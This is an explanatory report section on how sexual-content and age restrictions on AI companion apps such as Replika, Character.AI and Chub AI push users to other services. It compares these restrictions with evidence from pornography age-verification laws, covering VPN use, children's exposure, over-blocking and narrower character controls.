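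An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues supports this idea. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Users whose imagined companion turned cold expected to mourn it at an average of 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. The average for a cold companion fell to 39 when users could restore the old version. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a later comparison between Replika's change and OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both upset users, but the language of loss was stronger after Replika's change.

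None of this research measured sexual harm, followed users to other apps, or counted unwanted advances. App-store complaints about such advances fell sharply after Replika restricted erotic role-play, so the restriction may have helped some users while hurting others.

### Where did Character.AI's teenagers go?

No good count exists of where teenagers went after Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, doesn't report under-18s separately, according to Sherwood News' *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. Character.AI's chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, told The Verge that earlier restrictions had already sent young users to platforms that were "not as safe", according to Techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. He said fewer than 10 percent of users gave an age under 18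 but didn't say how many had left, and he had an interest in presenting his own platform as safer.

Some small developers openly recruited Character.AI users. Dennis Colley, who launched an app called HereHaven in January 2026, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he was trying to capitalise on people leaving Character.AI and that his core users were "16 to 25, give or take". Minh Luong said his platform, OpenCharacter, drew its first 10,000 users from Character.AI and other communities, partly by commenting on Reddit. OpenCharacter let people connect models that had no safety training, and it collected no data on users' ages.

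Moving to another service can also expose users to new harms. Seewa AI told users that their conversations were encrypted, but its sole developer could read them all, and users had uploaded intimate photographs.

These accounts show that some people moved, but not that most did. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users, while Character.AI has millions. The developers' figures also don't separate teenagers who left because of the ban from adults who left because of the filters.

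### Evidence from pornography laws

The data on pornography are much better. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) studied a changing panel of about 550,000 American internet users from 2022 to 2024. During those years, some states began requiring pornography sites to check users' ages, and Pornhub blocked access in nearly all of those states rather than check. The researchers compared browsing in each newly blocked state with browsing in states where Pornhub was still available, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after.

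Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 sites, about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws. People continued to spend another 30 on sites that complied, which the researchers attribute mainly to virtual private networks (VPNs), services that can hide a user's location. People moved 10 hours to sites that ignored the laws and stopped spending the other 10.

By the reasoning in the table, total harm would have risen only if an hour on the sites people moved to was more than twice as harmful as an hour on the sites they left. This assumes that watching through a VPN is as harmful as watching without one. Almost all the hours that moved went to two other very large sites, and there was no meaningful shift to obscure ones.

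The panel covered only adults, mostly on desktop computers, and missed private browsing. Its evidence about teenagers is therefore indirect, and it is contradictory. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, but the drop was larger on computers in homes with children than in homes without.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, found the same pattern in Google searches. They compared states that had passed age verification laws with a weighted combination of states that had not. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied were down 51 percent, searches for its main noncompliant rival were up 48 percent, and searches for VPNs were up 24 percent. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be used to calculate how many people switched to the rival or to a VPN.

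In Britain, visits to pornography sites fell by a third after age checks became compulsory in July 2025, according to MLex's *UK visits to porn sites fall by a third* (2025). The true fall is probably smaller, because British visitors who use VPNs can appear to be abroad. Daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 to 1.5 million by mid-August, then settled at around 900,000 in November, according to Jain's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage*.

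People may be less willing to switch companion chatbots than pornography sites. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of users who were upset when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. Only a few considered a competitor, because many felt that their companion could exist only on OpenAI's model. That attachment would keep some users from moving to another service after a restriction, but it would also make the restriction more painful. Someone who tries a new Character.AI character every evening would lose less by switching.

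### Does friction protect younger users?

Defenders of restrictions reply that a barrier can be worthwhile even if determined people get around it. A child who would drift into a sexual chat on a popular app may never look for another app that allows it.

The best evidence comes from Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026), which tracked the devices of 701 British children aged 8 to 14 after the age checks began. In a month, 8 percent opened a pornography site, and half of those children opened only sites with age checks. Nearly two-thirds of all visits lasted less than ten seconds, apparently because many children reached a barrier and left.

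The other half opened at least one site without age checks. In an earlier round of the study, one 14-year-old boy had spent 26 minutes on Pornhub and visited no other porn sites. In the later round he tried 25 sites and spent an hour on them, nearly half of it on a single site without checks. The checks may have made things worse for him. He is only one case, though, and Ofcom changed its methods between rounds, so it can't say whether children's overall exposure fell. The tracker also missed some VPN use. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) concludes that checks appear to deter children in many cases, but that unchecked sites are still too easy to find.

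Children's use of AI companions is concentrated on one service. In eSafety's survey, 5 percent of Australian children had used Character.AI, compared with 1 percent for Chai and less than half a percent each for Chub AI and Nomi. Effective safeguards on Character.AI would therefore reach most of the children who use companions, unless a large share of them moved to other services.

### Chub AI leaves Australia

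Chub AI shows how little a national rule can do about a website based elsewhere. The company told eSafety that it had blocked all explicit companions for Australian users from July 2025. Before it withdrew from Australia, users there who searched for some companions saw a notice that the law restricted the content, followed by "Please use a VPN".

On 1 October 2025, Chub AI blocked all access from Australia. eSafety lists the block among the positive developments since it sent formal notices to four companies, but it sent those notices on 16 October, two weeks later. Earlier contact with eSafety or the approaching rules may have prompted the block instead.

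The block relies on a visitor's apparent location, which the company had already told its users how to change. No one has published figures on how many Australians still visit. About 10,000 Australian children may have used Chub AI before it left the country, an estimate based on roughly eight children in the survey. Users who had stumbled on the site have probably lost access, but the most committed users may not have. The abusive characters remain available in other countries.

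*Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (Reuters, 2026) found no apparent steps to comply at 30 of 50 popular AI products a week before Australia's new codes took effect in March 2026. eSafety said it could act against app stores and search engines that give access to such services. That could reduce displacement more than pursuing each small site, since search engines accounted for about 30 percent of the British children's routes to pornography, but it would not affect models already on people's computers.

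### Who pays for over-blocking?

Adults lose access when a company finds it easier to block everyone than to check ages. In the Reuters review, 11 services had blanket filters or planned to block all Australians, while nine had introduced or announced age checks. Pornhub likewise blocked all users in most of the American states with age-check laws, although those laws were meant to keep out children.

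A broad filter is especially likely to affect writers and readers of dark romance, because the unequal power and violence in many popular Character.AI stories could trigger it. Kieserman and colleagues argue that safety tools should leave room for healthy sexual exploration.

Blocking can also cut young people off from support and from advice about puberty or sexual health. Critics quoted in Popular Science's *Online porn restrictions are leading to a VPN boom* fear that conservative lawmakers could treat LGBTQ+ material as "adult", which would isolate teenagers who live in difficult or abusive homes. This is a prediction about pornography laws rather than a measured effect of chatbot rules, but a chatbot filter that treats any mention of being gay as sexual would cause the same harm.

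Some survivors of abuse value their companions. In New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*, one woman who described childhood sexual abuse said that talking with her Replika felt like "finally getting my voice". Another said hers had freed her from a lifetime of toxic relationships, though she had also given up on human relationships altogether. Neither woman credits sexual role-play in her account, so a company might be able to restrict it without taking away what these women valued, but it can easily get this wrong, as Replika did with its 2023 update.

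Restrictions also take harmless uses away from teenagers. In The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), researchers who studied young users write that Character.AI's ban ended creative, playful and emotionally expressive experiments. No study has counted how many people are affected in any of these ways.

### Blanket bans or narrower rules?

A ban on sexual content, or on children, is simple. But banning all erotica also gives adults with ordinary tastes a reason to visit sites that host abusive characters, and it brings those sites paying customers.

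Controls on how users create and describe characters can target the worst material without restricting most adult fiction. A platform can refuse sexual characters who are minors, require permission to use a real person's name or photograph, and review characters before strangers can find them. These controls don't require adults to show identification.

These controls have to assess the character itself, not just the words in its description. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI screened new characters for slurs and profanity with a basic keyword filter, but the filter had not stopped the character described as a paedophile. A rule can also set the wrong limit. AICHIKI, a small role-play app run from Romania, requires characters to be presented as 16 or older, which still allows characters who are minors.

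People who want characters that one site forbids can move to another or run a model on their own computer, and López says some are teaching each other to build chatbots without safeguards. Refusing to publish a character still helps, because it keeps the character out of the search results of a service that millions of other people use, even if its creator continues the role-play elsewhere.
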